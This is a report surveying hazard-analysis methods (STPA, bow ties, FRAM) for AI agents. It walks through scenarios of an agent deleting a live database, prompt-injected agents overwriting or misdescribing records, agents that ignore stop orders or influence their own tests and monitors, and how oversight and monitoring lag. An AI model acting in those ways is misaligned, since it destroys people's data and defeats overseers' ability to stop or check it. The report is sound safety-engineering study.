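In LS-1, which leads to UCA-2, no component fails. The engineer asks the agent to empty the test copy of the database so that it can be refilled, but the agent uses a credential that opens the live database. The approval screen reads "Delete all 40,000 customer records". This summary is accurate, but it omits which database is affected because nobody designed the screen to show that. The engineer expects this command for the test copy and approves it, and the agent deletes the live records.

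The engineer needs to see the name of the database. The screen contained no mistake to find, so more care would not have helped, and neither would fewer approval requests. A count of the affected records would not help if the test copy has as many records as the live database.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test environment and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In this case, the agent held the false belief. A better approval screen would give a person the chance to notice the error, but it would not correct the agent's belief.

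In LS-2, missing feedback leads to UCA-4. The filter misses a hidden instruction, and the agent starts overwriting customers' phone numbers with blanks. The approval software holds back deletions but does not classify overwriting as destructive, so the engineer never sees the commands. Employees who notice a missing number assume the customer never gave one. Nobody calls the security team, so it does not revoke the credentials.

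In LS-3, the security team gives the right command at the right time, but the command does not work. The database checks credentials only at login, and the agent is already logged in. The team believes it has stopped the agent, but the agent keeps changing records until the connection closes. This scenario involves no unsafe control action, so analysts who stopped after step 3 would miss it.

LS-4 leads to UCA-5. To save time, someone has set up the backup program with the agent's credentials. The security team does not know this and revokes the credentials after a false alarm. The hourly copies stop, and the error messages go to an inbox that nobody reads. Weeks later the disk with the live database fails, and every recent change is lost.

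Each scenario leads to a requirement:

| Requirement | Traces back to |
|---|---|
| R-1: The approval screen must name the database that the command will affect, and must take the name from the connection, not from the agent's summary | LS-1, UCA-2, H-1 |
| R-2: If the agent changes more than 100 records in a minute, software must block further changes and alert the security team | LS-2, UCA-4, H-1 |
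| R-3: Revoking credentials must also close every connection opened with them, and the team must receive confirmation | LS-3, H-1 |
| R-4: The backup program must have its own credentials, and the security team must receive an alert if an hourly copy fails | LS-4, UCA-5, H-2 |

The codes are useful when the system changes. If the company later gives the agent read-only access to the live database, staff can follow the codes to see which requirements the company still needs. R-4 would stay, for example, because the company would still depend on its backups.

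Requirements can also create new hazards. R-2 would interrupt an agent that was correcting many wrong records, and those records would stay wrong. The company could let the engineer lift the limit for a particular task, but that would be a new control action. STPA is meant to be done in rounds, so the analyst would have to repeat step 3 for this new action.

Leveson and Thomas account for attackers by also asking whether someone could fake, alter, intercept or block a command or its feedback. In LS-1, an outsider's hidden instruction could make the agent describe the deletion of live records as work on the test copy. R-1 would still protect the company, because the name on the screen does not come from the agent. R-2 is weaker, because an attacker who knew about the limit could have the agent change 90 records a minute.

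### The same system in both analyses

The bow tie showed how heavily the company relies on the engineer's approval. STPA shows how this approval can fail even if the engineer is careful. The company can enter LS-1 on the bow tie as a degradation factor for the approval, with R-1 as the degradation control. Likewise, LS-3 is a degradation factor for the revocation.

LS-4 does not fit on this bow tie, because the top event is a destructive command from the agent. In LS-4 the agent does nothing wrong, and the harm begins when the security team responds to a false alarm. The company would need a second bow tie with a top event such as "the hourly backups stop and nobody notices". A company could therefore use STPA to find out which bow ties it needs.

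STPA deliberately leaves out how likely hazards are. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before a system has a detailed design, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. Records from older systems do not help when the new one is very different, and people are bad at estimating the chances of unusual events. On real projects, Leveson and Thomas have seen engineers dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a reasonable way they could happen.

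These are good reasons not to guess at rates while designing a system. They are less convincing once the system is running, because the company can then plant test commands and count how many the engineer approves.

Without rates, the invented company cannot tell whether to start with R-1 or R-4. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they trace back to, but here all four requirements trace back to both losses. The company also cannot calculate how much risk would remain after meeting all four. The engineer might still approve one bad command in ten for other reasons, and STPA provides no way to decide whether that is acceptable.

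STPA can also miss combinations of commands because, as Baumgart and Punnekkat object, analysts examine one control action at a time. Suppose the engineer approves a large repair of the database, and the security team sees a burst of changes and revokes the agent's credentials halfway through. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they leave the database half repaired. An analyst could still find this case in step 4, where Leveson and Thomas include conflicting commands among the possible causes, but the table of unsafe control actions does not directly prompt the analyst to look for it.

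Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a formal model of the states each part of the system can be in, to check whether all the parts hold consistent information about the whole system. This would be manageable for a company with one agent, but the number of combinations of states grows very quickly as agents are added. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several agents to future work.

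## What has STPA found when applied to AI systems?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers applied STPA to AI systems as different as a hospital alarm and the coding agents that AI developers use on their own software. Many findings concern people and organisations, such as a team never learning what happened to its safety requirements, or an order to stop coming too late. Most findings are plausible, but hardly anyone has checked them against a running system.

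### An alarm, an insulin pump and a storyboard

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, worked through the four steps for three kinds of AI system:

- an alarm, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies before their doctors suspect it;
- a program, under development in Canada, that learns how much insulin a diabetic patient needs and doses it through a pump without anyone's approval;
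- image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

For the alarm, they relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the developers. For the insulin program, they met with two researchers every month. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They drew three control structures for each system, covering stages such as collecting data, building the model and using it.

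The steps needed little adaptation. The main change was that Rismani and colleagues counted not only death and injury as losses but also poor performance and social harms, such as a physician's loss of reputation or a loss of creativity among artists. They recommend looking for such losses in published catalogues of AI harms and asking the people affected. They also found it hard to draw a system boundary around a model alone, because developers choose its data and design but do not control what it learns.

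In the control structure, an alarm is a command if the hospital requires physicians to act on it and feedback if they may ignore it. A false alarm is an unsafe control action in the first case and a misleading signal in the second, and the hospital would deal with these differently.

In one unsafe action that would be easy to overlook, the team that prepares the data trains the alarm on clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Such an alarm could do well in tests and still be useless, because it is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect anything. For the image generators, the analysis found a missing feedback loop. A responsible AI analyst sets safety requirements for the training data and a product manager passes them to the data scientists, but nobody reports back to the analyst about the finished dataset.

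Some entries apply the handbook's rules loosely. Rismani and colleagues count a pump's inability to release enough insulin as an unsafe control action. But if the program ordered the right dose, the command was safe, and the pump's failure to carry it out belongs in step 4.

They used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for analysts without training in system safety. Four graduate students tried out a draft. They concede that a map of commands and feedback leaves out much of how people work together, such as joint decisions, and that an analyst's values affect the result. They do not report whether any developer changed a system because of the analysis. None of the three cases involved an AI agent.

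### A table of reasons for losing control

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). Mylius found causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss.

In step 4 an analyst still has to think of the causes, and someone who knows little about AI may overlook some. Barrett and colleagues therefore compiled a table of AI-related causes in December 2025 to serve as prompts. Each row connects a hazard to a control action, a loss scenario and the characteristics of AI behind it. This is one row, set out vertically:

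| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase | Operation |
| Hazard | The system does not meet safety constraint X |
| Control action | Letting the AI system continue, or switching it off |
| What goes wrong | The controller does not give the command, or gives it for the wrong duration |
| Causal factor | The controller's process model is wrong |
| Loss scenario | The AI system has different goals from those its designers intended and its controller assumes, and follows commands only if they do not interfere with these goals |
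| Characteristics of AI | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness |

Outer misalignment means developers trained the system towards a different objective from the one they intended. Situational awareness is the system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who oversees it.

To use the row, the analyst replaces X with a real constraint. For the invented company, this could be that the live database must contain every record the company needs. Suppose training rewarded the agent for a tidy database, and the agent starts deleting records that look redundant. The security team assumes the agent's goal is to keep the records intact, so it mistakes the deletions for routine maintenance and leaves the agent running.

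The row combines two problems. The team may fail to stop the agent because of a false belief, or it may order the agent to stop and the agent may not obey. Better information about the deletions would help with the false belief. If the agent ignores orders, the team needs a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation, such as revoking its credentials and closing its connections. In the handbook's terms, only the false belief leads to an unsafe control action, so an analyst should split the row in two.

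Barrett and colleagues also present the row in reverse, from cause to effect, for people who work on AI governance. A regulator could start with outer misalignment and see which commands it might undermine.

Other loss scenarios involve no unusual behaviour by the AI system. A company that depends on an AI system may be unwilling to switch it off even when it knows it should. A government or company may relax a safety rule after a period without incidents because it mistakes luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary.

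They tried the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from these samples and then adjust the agent wrongly or not at all. In another, they add a single keyword and the agent becomes worse at detecting threats in general.

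Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, but they had written it themselves. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim it is complete. It covers only human controllers overseeing a system that contains AI, during operation.

### Tools, robots and drones

Several applications of STPA in early 2026 aimed to produce requirements that software could enforce. In January, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed using STPA to find the hazards in an agent's work, then turning the resulting requirements into formal rules that limit where the agent may send data and in what order it may use its tools. These rules would address the IBM developer's complaint about constraints that exist only in a prompt, and would reduce the number of approvals an agent needs from its user.

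Negri (2026) presented *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, an analysis from Amazon Robotics, at an MIT workshop in March. It covers a robot that carries goods at up to 2 metres per second through a warehouse where people also work. The robot recognises people with an AI system that combines a laser scanner and a camera. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions and nine selected scenarios. Most of the scenarios involve a false process model and no hardware failure.

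In one scenario, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the system's response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed travels about 4 centimetres during the original delay and 36 during the longer one, so it may stop too late to avoid hitting somebody who steps in front of it. In another scenario, the lighting changes and the AI system's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without an alarm. Negri gives no source for these figures and analyses an assumed design, so the figures may be illustrative.

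The analysis led to eight requirements. One is that the robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person who is too close. This requirement may not solve the problem of the overcrowded fleet, because the delay could occur before the robot has detected anyone. Negri proposes a program that monitors the robot and can slow it down in stages, and says the new design satisfies all eight requirements. Amazon had not yet scheduled the trials, which are to begin with ten robots.

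*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University paper from the same workshop, reports one of the few attempts to measure what such an analysis misses. The test case was an imaginary swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises through an AI agent. A blue team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for deliberate attacks, to predict attacks and choose defences. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks.

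Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team missed one of the red team's hazards, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. The red team came up with 21 attacks:

| Result | Attacks (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 |
| Not anticipated by the blue team | 11 |
| At least partly successful | 10 |

The blue team therefore missed about half of one opponent's ideas. Walsh and colleagues still conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks, which is fair, since the blue team anticipated the other ten. But the exercise is a good reason not to treat a finished analysis as complete. The blue team could have missed more than half of the possible attacks, because the red team will not have thought of everything either. The result also depends on the skill of a single blue team, and because the swarm was hypothetical, the success of an attack was judged rather than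 tested.

### A coding agent inside a generic developer

The most detailed analysis of a frontier AI developer is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026. They modelled a company whose engineers use a coding agent to work on the company's own software. The agent can change code and infrastructure, possibly including the systems that train and test it. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

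Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company as a generic one from published material by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from research on controlling AI agents, and from Californian and EU law. They assumed it already had reasonable controls, such as automated monitoring and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses to the company, which concern its intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over its infrastructure or code. They deliberately left out harm to society because they thought that mixing company and societal losses would make the analysis too diffuse. In an analysis like this, the Medicare breach would count as damage to OpenAI's reputation or legal position, and the harm to Australia would not appear. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on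 the lessons of past disasters for AI, argues that an analysis is valid only within the scope it sets, and that when an analysis is very detailed, people are more likely to wrongly assume that a system that passes it is safe.

Eight hazards can lead to the six losses. For each one, Carlucci and colleagues also wrote a constraint on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

| Hazard | Required response |
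|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Revoke the excess before the agent uses it |
| The agent's work enters the codebase without an effective independent check | Keep it from spreading until someone has checked it |
| Only automated tools filter the monitoring data before it reaches a person | Give that person the unfiltered data |
| The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
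| The agent works on a problem beyond those the company has validated it for | Halt the task or increase oversight |
| The agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
| The model influences the tests, monitors or data that the company uses to evaluate it | Set the affected material aside and replace it from independent sources |
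| The company can no longer safely undo the agent's changes or shut it down | Restore this ability before the agent continues |

The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security oversight team can stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from the three controllers' seven control actions.

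The analysis focuses most on the case where the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if the team does its job and the stop command works. In one scenario, the team recognises the problem, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, a warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that examines an agent's work after a session ends. By one published figure, a person reviews a flagged case after about 30 minutes. With monitoring that waits until the end, if an agent makes a harmful change in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a reviewer sees it about eight and a half hours later, when other software may already depend on it.

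The two scenarios need different remedies. If the procedure is slow, the company could let whoever is on duty stop the agent first and justify the decision afterwards. If the warning is slow, that authority won't help, so the company has to speed up the warnings or hold back the agent's changes until someone has reviewed them.

Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop to three hazards but overlook the one that fits best, an agent that works faster than its overseers. An engineer who started from that hazard and followed the codes linking the entries would not find the late stop.

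A language model wrote about 250 loss scenarios for this analysis, and another copy grouped them into 35 general types. Several describe familiar habits of organisations, such as each team assuming that another is watching, or people no longer reacting to warnings after seeing many harmless ones. A mistaken stop can also make colleagues less willing to comply with the next one. Carlucci and colleagues verified the scenarios but warn that the model's help may have affected which ones they considered.

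*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a change in the tool's guiding rules between two runs, and a report that goes out while known errors remain.

### Duties without a named owner

STPA requires the analyst to know who the controllers are, and public documents often do not name them. To find such gaps, Carlucci and colleagues used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method for examining a system that exists only as a written concept. STECA starts from a document describing who will operate the system and how. AI developers do not publish one, so the researchers wrote it from the public documents.

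They then listed 21 control relationships and looked for the controller, command, process and feedback in each. They recorded an absence instead of guessing when the sources did not answer a question about governance, but they assumed that developers follow practices too common to mention.

The result was about 50 items on which the published concept was incomplete or raised questions of consistency. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, so the questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The governance of these controls is much less clear. Four control actions have no named owner:

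- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of them;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so each developer presumably has someone who does this work. Carlucci and colleagues note that an owner missing from public documents may well exist inside the company. Outsiders cannot tell who it is or what information that person receives. The most serious gap is probably the missing owner for pausing a model. If a company really had none, the pause would be delayed while staff worked out who could order it.

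A similar gap affects controls that software enforces. For example, the documents describe a program that lets the agent run only commands on an approved list, but do not say who decides what is on the list. Reviewers look at code changes one at a time, so many small exceptions could each pass review without anyone checking whether the list as a whole is still safe.

Carlucci and colleagues also find that the documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may reduce it. However, their own table gives the executive in charge of safety the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of general decisions about scaling. The gap seems to be only that the documents name nobody with the authority to pull back a model already in use.

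Combining several companies into one generic company may also hide gaps, because the generic company has an owner even if only some of the developers name one. A study of a single developer could therefore find more gaps.

Public records can also support STPA outside the AI companies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (August 2026) uses STPA with algorithm registers, public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use, to map how these algorithms are governed.

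### Controls that weaken together

A policy without an owner may be sound at first and become unsafe over time. To study such changes, Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, the method that Slater and Hill had applied to the Buncefield controls. They modelled four activities: developers give the agent work, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests accept the code, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. In the background, one function provides the computers and another sets the policies. They then asked what could happen if several of these varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

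The main finding is that controls can weaken together without any of them failing. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, and reduce the margin for error.

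If three independent controls each miss 5% of harmful changes (an invented figure, like the others here), all three miss one harmful change in 8,000 (0.05³). If each control's miss rate drifts up to 10%, all three miss one in 1,000 (0.1³). Eight times as many harmful changes then get through, but a manager who looked at each control separately might not be alarmed, because each miss rate has only doubled.

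A new model can have a similar effect overnight. The company has adjusted its monitoring to the old model, so the monitoring no longer fits once staff start using the new one internally. This is easier to deal with than slow drift, because the company knows the date of the change and can test the controls beforehand.

As the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, reviewers also come to judge what is normal partly by that work. If the agent regularly makes a certain mistake, its tests may contain the same mistake and fail to catch it.

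The last pattern occurs within a single review. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent said, not whether the code is safe. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. The engineer at the invented company has the same problem when the approval screen shows the agent's summary of a command.

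These four patterns are hypotheses about what could happen. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, which requires observing them, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it is little help in analysing an agent that does. It normally treats technology as steady and people as variable, but the researchers had to drop that assumption for the agent. They also report two patterns that they discarded, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

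### Analyses from inside a company

The studies of frontier AI all rely on public or hypothetical material, and none checks its findings against what happens inside a developer. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They do not rank their hazards, because estimating likelihood and severity would require operating data that developers do not publish. Negri rates losses by severity, with injury to a worker as critical and downtime as moderate, but does not estimate how often they would occur.

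No frontier AI developer appears to have published an STPA of the controls on its own models. Negri's analysis comes from inside a company, but it concerns warehouse robots and an assumed design. The closest case at a frontier developer is Google's use of STPA to prevent outages of its software services. Google describes it as a "paper and pencil method" and is training more of its staff to use it.

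Thomas, Klein and Holthaus report in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, their slides from March 2026, that engineers using STPA took 26 hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that a company had already approved and was ready to release. They say fixing the flaws prevented an outage for every user in a region. In several other cases, STPA identified a flaw weeks before it led to a major outage.

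An outage that follows such a prediction is better confirmation than anything in the studies of AI systems. But the slides do not identify the flaws, and the presenters are two Google employees and a co-author of the STPA handbook, who all have some interest in the method's success. The services were not AI models, but Google also develops frontier models, so it has the trained staff and the systems to analyze its own AI controls.

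Someone inside an AI developer could quickly answer some of the open questions, such as who may pause a model and how long the last few stops took. Finding out whether controls weaken together would take months of records. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to share such figures with an auditor.

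## Which technique finds more, and how good is the evidence?

Analysts usually list more possible causes with STPA than with older techniques. It is much less certain that the longer lists make systems safer. Most of the comparisons are small, and several involve people who develop or teach STPA.

### The case against bow ties

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues decided against using bow ties to study coding agents. They argue that a bow tie needs a clear triggering event, and that people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without one.

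A developer could partly solve this by choosing a threshold as the top event, such as "the company can no longer undo the agent's changes from the past day", which staff could test for with a drill. The left-hand side of the diagram is harder to fix because each threat has to be enough to cause the top event by itself. When controls weaken gradually, no single exception to a permission or deleted monitoring rule is enough, and the diagram can't show many small causes that matter only together. For this kind of risk, Carlucci and colleagues were probably right to choose other methods, although they rejected the bow tie on theoretical grounds without trying it.

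Koessler and Schuett object that a bow tie assumes a linear chain from cause to consequence and ignores how causes, consequences and controls affect one another. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, where one company's decision to hurry changes what the others do.

Slater and Hill, who have taught and used bow ties for decades, accept that the diagrams are linear but defend them as a prompt for discussion that people at every level of an organisation can understand. They also want each barrier to be "effective, independent and auditable" and to have a named owner responsible for making sure it works. Requiring independence partly answers Koessler and Schuett, because a team that takes the requirement seriously has to ask what two barriers share. The diagram does not help answer that question, so Slater and Hill propose a separate model of how the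 barriers interact. They admit that this model takes deeper analysis and is harder to explain than a bow tie.

Leveson criticises bow ties for treating accidents as failures. In her view, this no longer fits systems that depend on software, because software doesn't wear out. It usually does what its developers intended, and the harm comes from wrong assumptions about the situation it would run in.

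Degradation factors partly address this criticism. At Bhopal, the Indian chemical plant where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the company had turned off a refrigeration system under economic pressure. A bow tie could show the refrigeration as a barrier and the economic pressure as a degradation factor, so the diagram can cover more than broken parts. It is less suited to cases where one working control defeats another, as the closed outlet did at Moerdijk, because each degradation factor belongs to a single barrier and nothing in the method prompts the team to compare barriers on different lines.

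Leveson's point about software also applies less to AI. A filter that runs on a language model catches some hidden instructions and misses others, so a company can measure its failure rate, much as it could for a valve.

Finally, as Koessler and Schuett point out, a bow tie may record only what people already know. The bow ties from Lee and colleagues' IBM interviews, for example, contained only what the developers could remember or work out on the spot.

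Recording existing knowledge can still be valuable if that knowledge is scattered. According to Leveson, the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants before the Moerdijk explosion. A bow tie workshop might have put the supposedly impossible reaction on the diagram if it had included someone from one of those plants, but not if only the Moerdijk designers had attended.

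### A fire that HAZOP missed

Leveson regards a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues as the best comparison so far of STPA with an older technique. The older technique was HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team reviews a plant's design and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure deviated from its intended value. Leveson considers HAZOP very powerful because it covers such deviations, whereas fault trees and bow ties cover only failures.

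The study concerned the carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant went into operation, an experienced HAZOP team had examined the design and recommended 436 actions, mostly about alarms, automatic interlocks, control actions and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not require the seal gas supply to shut off when a reactor called the methanator tripped. The HAZOP team had missed this gap.

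A team of STPA experts then analysed the same system and found the causes of the fire and the repairs the plant had since made. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

The STPA analysts did not know about the fire, its causes or the repairs. They could ask questions that their analysis raised about the system, but the answers could draw only on material from before the plant began operating. These precautions were sensible, but Leveson does not say who answered the questions, and a person who knew about the fire could have given hints without meaning to. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also appears from her reference list to be one of the authors, so a developer of the technique seems to have helped run the test.

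A bigger problem is that the researchers picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that accident. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented other fires, but there is no way to count those. Leveson also does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is impossible to tell how many useless ones came with the important one.

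Even so, the study is better evidence than an analysis of a famous accident. It suggests that skilled analysts can use STPA to find a real design flaw without knowing that it has already caused a fire.

### Twenty-one students and three systems

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and what would follow. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students analysed a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision.

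Each group used all three techniques, each time on a different system. The students had two hours of training before each task and then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software. They did not know what the researchers expected to find. These are the average results:

| Measure | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements that students reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
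| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Minutes needed | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took the students about 23% longer than FMEA but led to 36% more requirements, so they produced no fewer requirements per hour with it. The differences between STPA and each of the other techniques were statistically significant for both the number of requirements and the time taken.

Each group in the experiment handed in one joint report per task, so the average for each technique is based on only three reports, all by beginners.

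Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each technique's share of the requirements "recall", which normally means the share of the correct answers that were found. But they had no list of correct answers, so their figure measures only how long each technique's list was, and a pointless requirement counted as much as a vital one. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%. If the researchers had counted a requirement only once in the total when several groups found it, the shares would add up to more than 100%. Either no two techniques led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately.

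### STPA and a bow tie on the same system

*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) applies both techniques to an automated system that manages the water in a small hydroponic installation. The bow tie contained 22 preventive barriers and seven recovery barriers. The researchers identified 204 causal factors with STPA and developed 94 countermeasures from them.

The bow tie's 29 barriers are best compared with STPA's 94 countermeasures, not its causal factors, because a causal factor is a reason why something could go wrong, not a measure against it. Even this comparison overstates STPA's advantage, because some of the countermeasures were added to the information for users, and a page in a manual would not count as a barrier under the drawing rules for bow ties.

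STPA revealed several hazards with no visible connection to the bow tie's barriers, which supports the view that bow ties miss some hazards. The bow tie distinguished preventive controls from recovery controls, which the researchers consider an advantage. An engineer cannot tell from the counts how many of the 94 countermeasures the system needed.

Google used STPA to find critical flaws in a design it had already approved, but this evidence has a different weakness. STPA came after the ordinary review, and a second careful review with any technique would probably have found something. To know how much STPA contributed, Google would need another team to spend the same amount of time on the same design with a different technique.

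Many of the favourable results come from people close to STPA. Peper (2017) preferred STPA to an industry-standard assessment in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. Such researchers may well be right, but they are likely to use STPA more skilfully than the technique they compare it with. Leveson complains of the opposite bias in other comparisons, where the HAZOP teams were usually experts and the STPA teams often beginners. Both biases are plausible, and using equally experienced teams would remove them.

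### More causes, or different ones?

According to Koessler and Schuett, the risk researchers Rausand and Haugen think STPA may help to find different causes, not simply additional ones. If so, a company that replaced its older techniques with STPA would find some new causes but miss some that the older techniques would have found.

A researcher who publishes only the number of flaws each technique found cannot show whether using both finds more than using one. Suppose a team examining a system finds 12 real flaws with STPA and eight with a bow tie. If all eight are among the 12, the bow tie has added nothing. If only two are, the techniques together have found 18 flaws, and a company that used STPA alone would miss six that the bow tie found.

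Figures for the overlap are rare. One comes from a 2019 study of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014. Four analysts used CAST, which applies STPA's approach to past accidents, or AcciMap, which sorts causes by level, from equipment up to government. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), the causes found with the two methods overlapped by as little as 8%. Wording may explain part of the gap, since one method can split a cause that the other treats as a whole. But if the real overlap is close to 8%, Rausand and Haugen have a strong case, at least for accident analysis.

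The fertiliser study only partly fits their view. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve, but only the STPA team found problems such as missing logic in the automation. Leveson gives a long list of what the HAZOP team missed but does not discuss what the STPA team missed. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions, so it would be surprising if the STPA team had missed nothing.

### Analysts who disagree

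When different people use each technique, differences in the results may partly reflect the people rather than the techniques. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA with three other methods on a hypothetical workplace and checked the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst used each of the four methods, so the STPA analyst may have been the best of the four.

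*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined the consistency (reliability) and accuracy (validity) of results from STPA and two similar methods. Participants found the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no significant differences between them. A long list of risks from STPA may therefore be inaccurate.

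Researchers have also tested CAST for agreement between analysts. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, 30 safety practitioners analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. For ten of them, the researchers also compared each person's results with everyone else's. Agreement was again weak to moderate, but was significantly better for CAST than for the two other methods in the study.

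The researchers gave a finished control structure and 17 contributory factors to these practitioners, who only had to assign the factors to the right places. Most analysts have to draw the control structure and think of the causes themselves, so they would probably agree even less.

A company can reduce the problem by having several people work separately and then merging their results. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that, with a related method, individual participants did poorly but their pooled analyses matched an expert's significantly better. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that merging also combines everyone's mistakes. Someone therefore has to remove the errors from the merged list.

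Nobody seems to have tested bow ties in the same way. Companies' diagrams varied widely in quality, which suggests that agreement was poor, at least before the industry had common rules. Carlucci and colleagues defend STPA by saying that qualitative methods are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to checking, not to eliminate them. This is a reasonable defence of both techniques, but only if a second person does the checking.

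### Cost and missing rates

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with a bow tie because of the time STPA takes. Leveson replies that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once people have training and experience, though she wants more evidence on how its cost compares with HAZOP's.

The studies are consistent with STPA being slow for beginners and fairly quick for experts. The students in Stuttgart took 22 minutes longer with STPA than with FMEA, while the experts at the fertiliser plant needed less than half the time HAZOP took. An AI developer without trained staff can expect to be slow at first, like the students. It will also need time to assess and build the countermeasures, which takes longer for 94 of them than for 29.

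STPA also gives no failure rates. This matters little for a catastrophic loss of control, because no other method can supply credible rates either. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no such catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to count, and that there is no agreed way to break one down into steps with separate probabilities. They fear that numbers would give a false impression of precision.

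The lack of failure rates matters more for ordinary harm, such as deleted records, which a company can measure. A bow tie does not provide these rates, but each barrier is an obvious place to record one. An STPA scenario often combines a false belief, a missing signal and bad timing, so it is much harder to define what its failure rate would refer to.

### People and models that act with intent

STPA treats deliberate and accidental causes alike. Leveson explains that analysts look for any scenario that leads to a loss, so that designers can remove it. This worst-case approach helps when analysing attacks, because an attacker can arrange a coincidence that would almost never happen by accident.

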